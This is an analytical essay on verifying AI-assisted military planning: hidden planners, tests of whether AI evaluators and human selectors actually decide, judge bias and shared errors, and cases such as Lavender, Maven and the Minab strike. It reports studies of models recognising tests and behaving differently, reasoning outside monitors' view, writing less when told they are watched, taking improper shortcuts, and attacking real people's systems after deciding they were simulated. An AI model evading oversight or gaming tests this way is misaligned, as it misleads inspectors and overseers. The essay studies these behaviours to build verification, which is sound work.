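An undeclared parallel system is the hardest thing to rule out. It needs very little equipment. If a state produces 1,000 plans a month at 5,000 words each, they come to about 7 million tokens, which a server producing 1,000 tokens a second would write in about two hours.

Most research on finding undeclared AI work concerns much larger projects. In computing-power accounting, a data centre's operator declares every job run on its chips. Inspectors check samples of those jobs, then add up the declared chip-hours to see whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden project. Baker and colleagues also propose using sensors to look for signs of hidden work, such as chips drawing more power than the declared jobs need.

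Such accounting could expose the training of a large new model, which occupies thousands of chips for months. But if inspectors can account for 99% of the work in a centre with 10,000 chips, the remaining 1% equals 100 chips running full-time, far more than a secret planner needs. Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale use could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. Better sensors may not solve this, because a secret planner would do the same kind of work as the declared one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical measurements from an Nvidia chip to check declared work, but the current drawn by the two planners might look much the same.

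It may be easier to monitor the data leaving a computing centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable into the centre to hash everything that passes through. An auditor could later demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. This applies the glass box to a whole building. A secret planner inside would have to send its plans out through a monitored cable, hide them in innocent-looking text, or have somebody carry them out. Reproducing outputs exactly would make hidden messages much harder to send. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds physical monitoring to guard against the remaining routes.

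None of this helps if the planner is in a building the inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites and other methods can find most sites with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, unless someone is deliberately hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. The paper also estimates that around a million AI chips worldwide can't be traced to an owner. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

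A state could bypass the declared system without using any chips. The small group around Brezhnev planned the invasion of Afghanistan without a computer, and a few officers with a map could plan an invasion the same way today.

Inspectors might therefore learn more from whistleblowers and interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that people would come forward, because states would sign such an agreement only when fear of AI was widespread. This argument is weaker for war planning. An engineer who reports a dangerous AI project may believe that reporting it protects everyone, including their own country, but an officer who reports a secret plan to a rival state would probably be charged with treason. A secret planning cell is also small, so few people could report it.

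Intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit an insider without the declaring state's consent, but their task is harder than searching for secret nuclear programmes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Planning needs even fewer chips than this research does.

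Carrying out a secret plan takes many more people than writing it, because crews have to sail and depots have to issue fuel. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared so they can spot falsehoods. A ship's officers could similarly see the list of orders that the state claims to have sent them. An officer who remembers an order missing from the list has found a possible bypass of the declared system, even without knowing anything about the planners.

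### Tracing actions back to records

An inspector can also start with something the declaring state's forces did and ask for the planning record behind it. This may help reveal a secret planning system, because the state can hide the computers but usually has to carry out the plans in the open to achieve anything.

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recommends a similar approach for autonomous weapons, in which investigators look at how drones behaved in combat and then examine the wreckage. Very fast reactions, or hundreds of drones adapting to events together, suggest that no human made the decisions. A recovered drone was probably acting by itself if it had no means of receiving commands, and probably wasn't if it lacked a specialised AI chip. However, drones following a preset route can also look coordinated, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

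Speed is a useful clue in planning too. If twelve ships leave three ports within four minutes of an incident, and the record shows a selector choosing the plan only after twenty minutes, the record doesn't explain the departure. The fleet may have been following a contingency plan that people approved months earlier, so the inspector should ask for the record of that plan.

Inspectors can't trace every action, but they can detect a bypass by tracing a random sample. The office adopts 540 plans a year. Suppose each leads to one visible action, and another 28 actions come through a bypass. About 5% of the 568 actions then have no genuine planning record. The chance that a random sample of 60 actions includes none of these is about 0.95 to the 60th power, or 0.05, so tracing 60 actions would find at least one with about 95% probability.

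Detecting a smaller share of bypassed actions takes a proportionally larger sample. If only 1% of actions bypassed the office, 60 tracings would have a 45% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 300 for the same 95% chance. If only one action in the year bypassed the office, 60 tracings would have little more than a one-in-ten chance of including it, and it might be the action that mattered most. Inspectors should therefore trace every action they see that involves force, and sample from the rest.

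The calculation works only if the inspector draws the 60 actions from a list based on independent observation, such as satellite images, coastal radar, the position signals that ships broadcast, or reports from fishing crews. The declaring state's own register leaves out the 28 bypassed actions, so an inspector could trace all 540 entries and find nothing wrong.

Independent observation misses some actions, and a state hiding a bypass will try to make sure the bypassed actions are among them. If the rival sees all 540 declared actions but only half of the 28 that bypassed the system, the bypassed share on its list falls to 2.5%, and the chance of finding one in 60 tracings falls to 78%. Cyberattacks and secret deliveries may never appear on the list. The inspector may also hesitate to ask about everything on it, because asking why a submarine left port on 3 March reveals that somebody saw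 it leave. A third-country team could hold both lists and report only the mismatches, though the declaring state would still learn something from each one.

A missing record doesn't prove that anyone bypassed the system, since a captain may have changed course to avoid a storm, or another office may have planned the voyage. The two states should agree beforehand which actions need a record from this office, such as any trip by an armed ship within 20 miles of the disputed island. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation if the answer isn't good enough.

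A state that expects tracing could have the declared office write up each secret decision before the ships move. Every action would then have a properly sealed record, and inspectors checking a sample would find nothing wrong. But the secret planners would have to show their plans to the declared office's staff, any of whom might talk.

Tracing is also slow. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. At sixty tracings a year, the five done in a month have only a 23% chance of finding a bypass that carries 5% of actions. A state preparing a surprise attack could accept that risk for a month, though the risk would be much harder to accept for a state that wanted to run its everyday operations through a bypass for years.

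## Testing whether the AI evaluators affect the outcome

Suppose an inspector has traced an order to a genuine record, in which the evaluators rejected 17 of the 20 plans for that request. The inspector still doesn't know whether the order would have been different without the evaluators.

The inspector can't tell from the evaluators' overall rejection rate of 85% whether they affect the outcome, because the rate could come from careful criticism or from filler plans planted to be rejected. The inspector has to change something and see whether the orders change.

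Influence is also different from competence and independence. An office could obey an evaluator that judges plans by coin toss, or ignore an excellent one. An influential and competent evaluator can still miss the flaws that matter most if it isn't independent, meaning that it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. Removing an evaluator or reversing its verdicts tests its influence. Seeded plans mainly test competence, but they can also test independence if their flaws are ones the generator tends to produce.

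### Removing or swapping an evaluator

The inspector draws 50 past requests and reruns them on a copy of the office, with one evaluator switched off so that every plan passes it. The inspector then counts how many requests lead to a substantially different order, such as one calling for a different level of force.

Some orders would change anyway, because neither language models nor people always repeat their choices. As a control, the inspector should rerun the same requests with the evaluator still on. If 12 of the 50 orders change without the evaluator and 10 change with it, the test provides no good evidence that the evaluator made a difference.

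This noise can be large. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), language models chose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner 55.4% of the time. An inspector should therefore keep the plans in the same order in every run, or run every comparison in both orders.

Replacing the evaluator with a different model is a less drastic version of the test. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. In that experiment, the verdicts directly decided the outcome. If a swap in the planning office changed many verdicts but no orders, something other than the verdicts would be deciding the orders.

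An evaluator can change how plans are ranked, and which go ahead, without making the selection better. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure what a checker adds by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of the generators' plans are sound and 75% of the plans that pass the evaluator are sound, the gain is 15 percentage points. If the gain is zero, the plans that pass are no more likely to be sound than the generators' plans as a whole.

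The removal test can miss an evaluator's effect in two ways. First, if two evaluators would both catch the same flaw, switching off either one changes nothing, so neither appears to have an effect. The inspector should therefore switch off all the evaluators together and then restore them one at a time. Second, rerunning old plans won't reveal any influence the evaluator has already had on what the generators write. The generators would have to write new plans, possibly after some retraining, with the evaluator absent throughout.

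### Reversing a verdict

In a verdict-reversal test, the inspector changes one verdict in a past decision, keeps everything before it the same, and lets the copy of the office continue until it issues an order. The expected result depends on the direction of the change.

If the evaluator really has a veto, the order should change every time the inspector changes "pass" to "reject" for the plan that the selector adopted. Changing "reject" to "pass" only adds a plan to the selector's list. She will pick the restored plan about a quarter of the time if she then has four equally attractive plans, but almost never if it was a filler plan. The inspector should therefore restore plans that were close to passing.

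A reversed verdict also needs a new reason, because "reject" followed by praise would look like a mistake. If an approval is changed to a rejection, someone has to write a plausible criticism that matches the original praise in length and tone. The control runs should keep the original verdict but reword its reason, so that any effect of the rewriting appears in them too.

Suppose the inspector draws 40 adopted plans at random from the past year, changes the evaluator's "pass" to "reject" in each, and finds that every order stays the same. If reversals changed the outcome at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no change in 40 plans would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 7%. If the office told the inspector that this evaluator could stop any plan, that claim was false.

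The limit of 7% covers only the kinds of request in the sample. If the office handles 12 requests a year that involve force, and the inspector reverses one verdict in each without changing any outcome, the true rate of changed outcomes could still be as high as 22%. Lowering the limit to 1% for any one kind of request would take about 300 reversals, again with no change in outcome.

If the inspector restored forty rejected plans and the final choice never changed, the result would be harder to interpret. If those plans were as attractive as the others, the inspector would expect about ten changes, and the chance of seeing none would be around one in 100,000. The evaluator may have no influence, or it may have rejected only plans that no sensible selector would have adopted. Another evaluator may also have rejected the same plan, in which case the inspector has to reverse both verdicts.

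### Seeded plans and matching sound ones

The evaluator's judgment of a seeded plan is easiest to interpret beside its judgment of a sound version of the same plan. The inspector might take a good plan for escorting the ferries and make a copy in which the frigate runs out of fuel on the ninth day. The two versions go to the evaluator at different times, mixed in with ordinary plans.

If there are 20 such pairs and the evaluator rejects 18 of the flawed plans, it is good at spotting these flaws only if it accepts most of the sound plans. Rejecting two of the sound plans would fit that description, but rejecting 17 would mean it rejects nearly everything. Even if it rejected all 20 flawed plans, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

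The inspector then follows each rejected plan to see whether it becomes an order in the exercise. If the office carries out seeded plans that the evaluator correctly rejected, the evaluator is competent but doesn't affect the outcome. A seeded plan that gets past the evaluator goes to a selector, who may also miss the flaw, since people often miss rare flaws.

Plans should carry no sign of who wrote them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models scored selections of matched quality higher when they were labelled as the model's own work and lower when they were labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had made them. Style could also reveal the author, so the office's generator should rewrite both versions of each plan.

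The choice of flaws matters even more, because if the declaring state supplies them, it will pick ones that its evaluators catch. The inspector should choose some and take others from plans that passed evaluation and later went wrong, since those are most likely to show whether the evaluator shares the generator's blind spots.

### What copies and exercises leave out

Running these tests on the live system would need safeguards, since reversing a rejection could send a frigate towards a real patrol. A copy of the software avoids this risk and can work through a year of requests overnight, but it doesn't reproduce outside pressure, such as a commander telephoning to ask why a plan is late. The selectors may also remember the original decision, so other officers would have to take their place. If the inspector stops at the list of plans the selector would have seen, the test measures only the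 evaluator's influence on that list.

An exercise involves the real staff, but nothing is at stake. A commander who would overrule an evaluator during an actual dispute over the island has little reason to do so when no ships will sail. Exercises therefore tend to overstate an evaluator's influence, and a dishonest state can rig one, so a negative result is more convincing than a positive one. If the evaluator can't change an order even in an exercise, it probably can't in a crisis either, unless the staff weren't taking the exercise seriously.

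The office could get closer to real conditions by passing seeded plans through its live system and blocking the final order. Only a few people would know about the block. However, the block might fail, and staff who learned of the practice would start to suspect that every unusual plan was a test.

### Do evaluators favour their own developer's work?

If one developer supplies both the generator and the evaluator, perhaps under a single contract, the evaluator might rate the generator's plans too highly.

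Awuni and colleagues looked for such favouritism in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, each a family of related, publicly downloadable models from one developer. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgements. No judge scored its own text. Qwen's answers were better, which was the main reason its judge looked heavily biased towards Qwen in a simple comparison. The researchers therefore compared how each family's answers did with that family's judge and with the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

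Familiarity seems to account for much of this preference. On average, the judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a same-family answer as to each token of an answer from another family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. The researchers don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, but it suggests that a judge can favour a related model without identifying it.

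Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a reason to doubt earlier, larger estimates of self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained, and on one dataset a Gemma model still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points.

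Chae and colleagues found no self-preference when they hid who had made each selection, and a small effect in the opposite direction after they adjusted for quality and for how harshly each judge scored. Hiding authorship is easy, so an office that buys everything from one developer should at least do that.

The remaining bias would matter less if a single generator wrote all 20 plans. An evaluator that favours that generator's style might pass more of the plans, but the bias wouldn't lead it to rank one above another. The bias would do more harm if the office added a second generator from another developer to give the selector a real choice, because an evaluator from the first developer would then favour the first generator's plans.

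### Errors that models share

Even without favouritism, a bad plan can also pass because the evaluator makes the same mistake as the generator. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

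Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two points on that set of questions and seven on another. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Adding a model from a second developer therefore solves only part of the problem of shared errors, and using more accurate models may make the rest of it worse.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

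9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar judges to the panel could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%.

People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible answers. Whether there is a fuel shortage is less open to interpretation. But the panel was also worth about two votes on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two answers.

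With this much correlation, the planning office's second evaluator would still help, but much less than an independent one would. If each evaluator misses one bad plan in ten, about 4.5 in 100 bad plans would get past both (0.01 + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9), compared with one in 100 if their misses were independent.

Buying a different type of evaluator may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how ordinary language models and specialised decision models score work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

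There is still a good case for using models from more than one developer. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Checking helped most when the checker and the model that wrote the answer came from different families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own work. Stronger models were better at checking answers from other families but no better at checking their own.

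Applying the same standards doesn't necessarily make an office's generator and evaluator reliable, though the office might claim it does. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports an experiment, using 491 concepts, in which each of ten models was asked to produce something that met a criterion and then to judge whether it did. In a medical case study, the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the errors that doctors had identified. This association doesn't show that consistency caused the errors, but consistency didn't prevent them.

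The inspector can test whether two evaluators are independent by giving both the same 100 seeded plans. Suppose each misses ten. If their misses are independent, they should have about one in common. If they have nine in common, the second evaluator adds almost nothing, even if it comes from a different company.

### Whether models can judge plans

An independent evaluator might still not be very good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. This is fairly similar to judging military plans, because the judge has to predict whether a proposal will work before anyone tries it, and there is no answer key.

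A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The estimate for human researchers was 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Most models did about as well as guessing. Each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test gives little evidence about which model is best.

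Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A developer that supplies an excellent generator may therefore supply a poor evaluator, so the inspector has to test the evaluator separately.

An evaluator may also be much better at some parts of its job than others. Lu and colleagues found that checking was most useful for mathematical and logical problems. An evaluator might catch nearly every fuel error but do little better than chance at predicting how a foreign captain will react to an escort. A test that used only plans seeded with arithmetical errors would overstate its overall ability.

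Flaws of judgement are harder to seed because experts may not agree that they are flaws. In the TASTE study, agreement between researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Inspectors would first need a panel of officers to settle the answers. They could also reuse work that experts have already marked. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and uses the reviewers' scores for soundness. Old staff-college exercises with examiners' marks might serve the same purpose.

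An AI evaluator may have little influence because its judgments are poor. A selector who has found over two years that an evaluator's warnings are no better than chance has good reason to ignore them. The inspector would be right to record that the evaluator has little effect on which plan is chosen, but this doesn't show that the office set it up to deceive anyone.

### Reasons that may not have produced the verdict

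An AI evaluator may reach its verdict without using the reasoning in its written criticism. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which models solved mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

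This shows that a model can do without written steps, but it doesn't prove that the steps have no effect when the model writes them. Experiments on AI judges suggest that written reasoning often changes their judgments less than one might hope. Kohli found that the nine judges were still worth only about two votes when they reasoned in writing first. Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that written reasoning reduced self-preference.

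An inspector can test a written reason in much the same way as a verdict. Suppose an evaluator writes that the frigate has fuel for 14 days and then passes a two-week plan. The inspector changes "14" to "9" in the evaluator's reasoning and lets the model continue from there. If it still passes the plan, that step probably didn't affect the verdict. As a control, the inspector also changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the ship's name. The test fails if the model changes the figure back to 14, because it may then pass the plan just as if it had ignored the step. The inspector should read what the model writes after the change before counting the result.

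If one developer supplies both models, the generator's case for a plan and the evaluator's case for approving it may sound alike because similar training taught them to write that way, so inspectors shouldn't count two matching explanations as two pieces of evidence. Inspectors may also have less reasoning to read if the models know they are being monitored. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after OpenAI told them they were being monitored.

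### Would the generator and evaluators collude?

Drexler expects collusion between AI components to be fragile. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that collusion requires several systems to cooperate towards a shared, improper goal, while a well-designed arrangement gives them opposing jobs. Training the systems differently and limiting their communication make cooperation harder still. Drexler concludes that people can trust the structure without trusting every component, because no single component is critical.

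The experiments on self-preference offer this argument some support. An evaluator would have to recognise a generator's plans to protect them deliberately. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference when authorship was hidden, and Roytburg and colleagues found that ordinary uncertainty explained most of the effect they examined. But none of these experiments gave the models a shared goal, so they provide little evidence about a generator that is trying to get a plan past its critics.

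Shared errors are a bigger difficulty for Drexler's conclusion. If two models overlook the same shoal on a chart, the ferry runs aground even though they haven't colluded, and limiting communication between them wouldn't have helped. Different training is supposed to prevent shared errors as well as collusion, but in Kohli's experiment seven families of models supplied only about two votes' worth of independent judgement.

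Opposing roles may help less than the word "adversarial" suggests, especially if one model plays both proposer and critic. Telling a model to look for faults could make it stricter, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. Rewording the prompt hardly changed Kohli's result, although every prompt asked for the same judgement and none told a model to attack another's work.

The argument is therefore stronger against a conspiracy among the models than against a blind spot they share. If one developer supplies every model, the office loses the benefit of different training and keeps only the opposing roles and the limits on communication. It would gain more from a different kind of check than from another language model. *Role Architectures* notes that general AI systems can use specialised tools, including ordinary software. A program that calculates fuel use from the ship's logs is unlikely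 to share a language model's mistakes about fuel. No such program exists for predicting a foreign captain's reaction, so for that the office would need people with their own sources of information.

### When the evaluator recognises a test

Seeded plans work best if the evaluator treats them like any other plan, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found, in one pre-release test, that in 96% of runs Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

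Models from both likely rivals, the United States and China, can recognize when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. Neither country's inspectors can assume that the other's AI evaluators will take a seeded plan at face value.

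A model that notices it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was correct, and lowered them if it was wrong.

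Newer models may react more strongly to signs of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version. Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company linked such awareness to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that this figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.

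A seeded plan could therefore make an evaluator look better or worse than it is. If the evaluator infers that the inspector is looking for fuel errors, it may check fuel more carefully than it does in normal use. If it wrongly infers that the test is about the laws of war, it may concentrate on those and miss a fuel error it would normally catch. The matching sound plans show whether an evaluator becomes stricter about everything, but not whether it becomes more careful only when it infers that it is being tested.

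Inspectors can reduce the problem by using only a few seeded plans, basing them on real ones and varying their flaws. They should also compare the results with the evaluator's ordinary work. If an evaluator catches 19 of 20 seeded fuel errors, but monitoring records show that ships regularly ran short of fuel on plans it had passed, its test score overstates its everyday performance.

Verdict reversal is less exposed to this, because the inspector supplies the verdict and the evaluator's behaviour doesn't affect it. The AI systems that act on the verdict might still notice something odd. Removal has the same advantage for the evaluator that is switched off, but not for those that remain.

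Models also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model tried to attack the computer systems of real people who had no part in its task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. In a planning office that runs frequent exercises, an evaluator could mistake a real plan for an exercise and pass a strike it would otherwise have rejected. Inspectors should therefore search the evaluators' written reasoning on real requests for any suggestion that the situation is an exercise, although a model that can reason without writing may leave no trace of this.

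## Testing whether the human selectors decide

Even influential evaluators only determine which plans reach a human, and the American and Chinese promises concern what the human does next. An inspector can begin by checking how much time the selectors have, because this takes little more than arithmetic.

The planning office's three selectors work a combined 480 hours a month. With 150 plans to consider, they have 3.2 hours for each. A 5,000-word plan takes about 20 minutes to read, which leaves time to compare it with the alternatives, study a chart and call the fuel depot.

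Suppose a crisis over the disputed island then produces 1,500 plans in one day, and each selector works 12 hours. They have 36 hours between them, or 86 seconds per plan, which is enough to read about 360 words. If they read whole plans, they would finish only 108. They would more likely rely on summaries written by AI systems.

These figures are upper limits. The planning record gives the time a plan arrived and the time the selector chose, but she may have been doing something else in between, and a dishonest office could tell its selectors to wait before choosing. Short times are therefore better evidence than long ones. A selector who adopts an unfamiliar 5,000-word plan after 40 seconds can't have read it.

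An average review time can hide very short reviews of the plans that matter most. If the selectors spend three hours on each of 140 routine plans and two minutes on each of the ten that involve force, the average is still 2.8 hours. The inspector should look separately at the plans involving force and at the busiest days of the year.

The office's rules should also specify what happens to a plan when a selector runs out of time to review it. If unread plans lapse, overload only slows the office down, but if they go ahead unless she objects, her veto won't stop the plans she has no time to read.

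An exercise can show how much a shortage of time affects the selectors' decisions. The inspector gives them three similar sets of plans, each including some flawed ones, and allows three hours per plan for the first set, 20 minutes for the second and 86 seconds for the third. If the selectors refuse 15% of the flawed plans and 15% of the sound ones at the fastest pace, their refusals are unrelated to the flaws. The inspector can then check the records to see how many real decisions they made at that pace.

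### Lavender and Maven

The best-known figure for human review of AI targeting is 20 seconds, from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation of the software that Israel used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. According to Utrecht University, the investigation drew on six intelligence officers. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed them all in 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

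The Israeli army says the software only advises and humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The newspaper also repeats the magazine's finding that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, for example because a man had the same name as a Hamas member. An officer could not catch that mistake by checking that the target was male, however long the check took.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) doubt early reports that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. This is compatible with the officer's account, since somebody may spend 20 seconds on a target because the rules require no more. If they are right, the most important human decision came when commanders set the threshold, and an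 inspector who timed only individual approvals would miss it.

The American figure is easier to misread. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel, with help from the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is one target every 86 seconds, by coincidence the same figure as in the planning office's crisis. But this is the rate of strikes, not the time spent reviewing each target, since many people can review targets at once. If 100 reviewers had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, they would have had 72 minutes per target.

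Much of the review may also have happened earlier. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the US military had compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, and that human reviewers would normally check such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, but gave no number. An inspector would need the reviewers' own logs to establish when the review happened and how long it took.

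Maven also does several jobs that an open agency would keep separate. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the software, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It helps identify targets, finds the unit best placed to attack each one, and suggests the route and the weapon. A commander can choose a strike by clicking on a screen. Because the same system supplies the facts, the plan and the ranking, a commander who wants to check any of them needs a source outside Maven.

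### The school at Minab

On the first day of that war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

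The reports largely agree that American records still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the core finding of a preliminary American inquiry was outdated target coding. By June, Washington had not formally admitted causing the deaths, although the commander of US forces in the region testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

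AI's part in the strike is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing changes visible in satellite images, and American officials had told the *New York Times* something similar. In October, however, Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes's summary of that investigation adds that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. These accounts could all be true if people left a wrong label in a database and other people trusted it more once it came back to them as a recommendation from Maven.

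Accounts of the warnings also differ. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites press reports that an analyst questioned the site's status in 2019, and complains that nobody heeded the concern. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes a note that nobody saw, in systems that did not communicate with each other. CNN's sources, however, say in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders rushing to supply targets bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were built into the software for developing targets.

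A rival would draw a different conclusion from each of these versions. If nobody saw the analyst's note, the people approving the strike lacked information. If staff approved whatever Maven recommended, they had almost no real authority. But if commanders saw the alerts and dismissed them to save time, humans did make the decision, and they made it badly. An inspector can therefore find that the selectors have real authority and still have good reason to fear how they will use it.

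### What a selector can know without the machine

Gubrud and Altmann proposed requiring the commander of an attack to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh the military aim against the harm, "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". A commander who lacks that information would have to hold fire.

The Pentagon's rules required a human operator to "select" targets but defined selection only as determining that a target is to be engaged. An operator with one target on the screen might meet that requirement by saying "Go". One proposal to close this gap would require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select an ambiguous target and another to begin the attack.

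Taken literally, the standard is almost impossible for a modern headquarters to meet, because even a radar screen shows processed data. A planning office where AI writes both the plan and the criticism of it is further from meeting the standard, because both documents may rely on the same wrong database entry.

A workable version would apply only to the facts that could change the selector's decision. For each of these, she should have time to reach a source that neither the generator nor the evaluator produced. In the ferry example, the ship's engineer can tell her how much fuel there is, and a coastal radar station can tell her where the foreign patrol is. For the patrol captain's likely reaction, she needs an officer who has dealt with that coastguard. She could make all three calls in 3.2 hours but couldn't finish even one in 86 seconds.

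Minab suggests that human sources aren't enough if they are out of date. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. But a reviewer who saw only the old file would have had little reason to doubt it. Specialists in civilian harm might have looked further, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site, which it linked partly to staff cuts.

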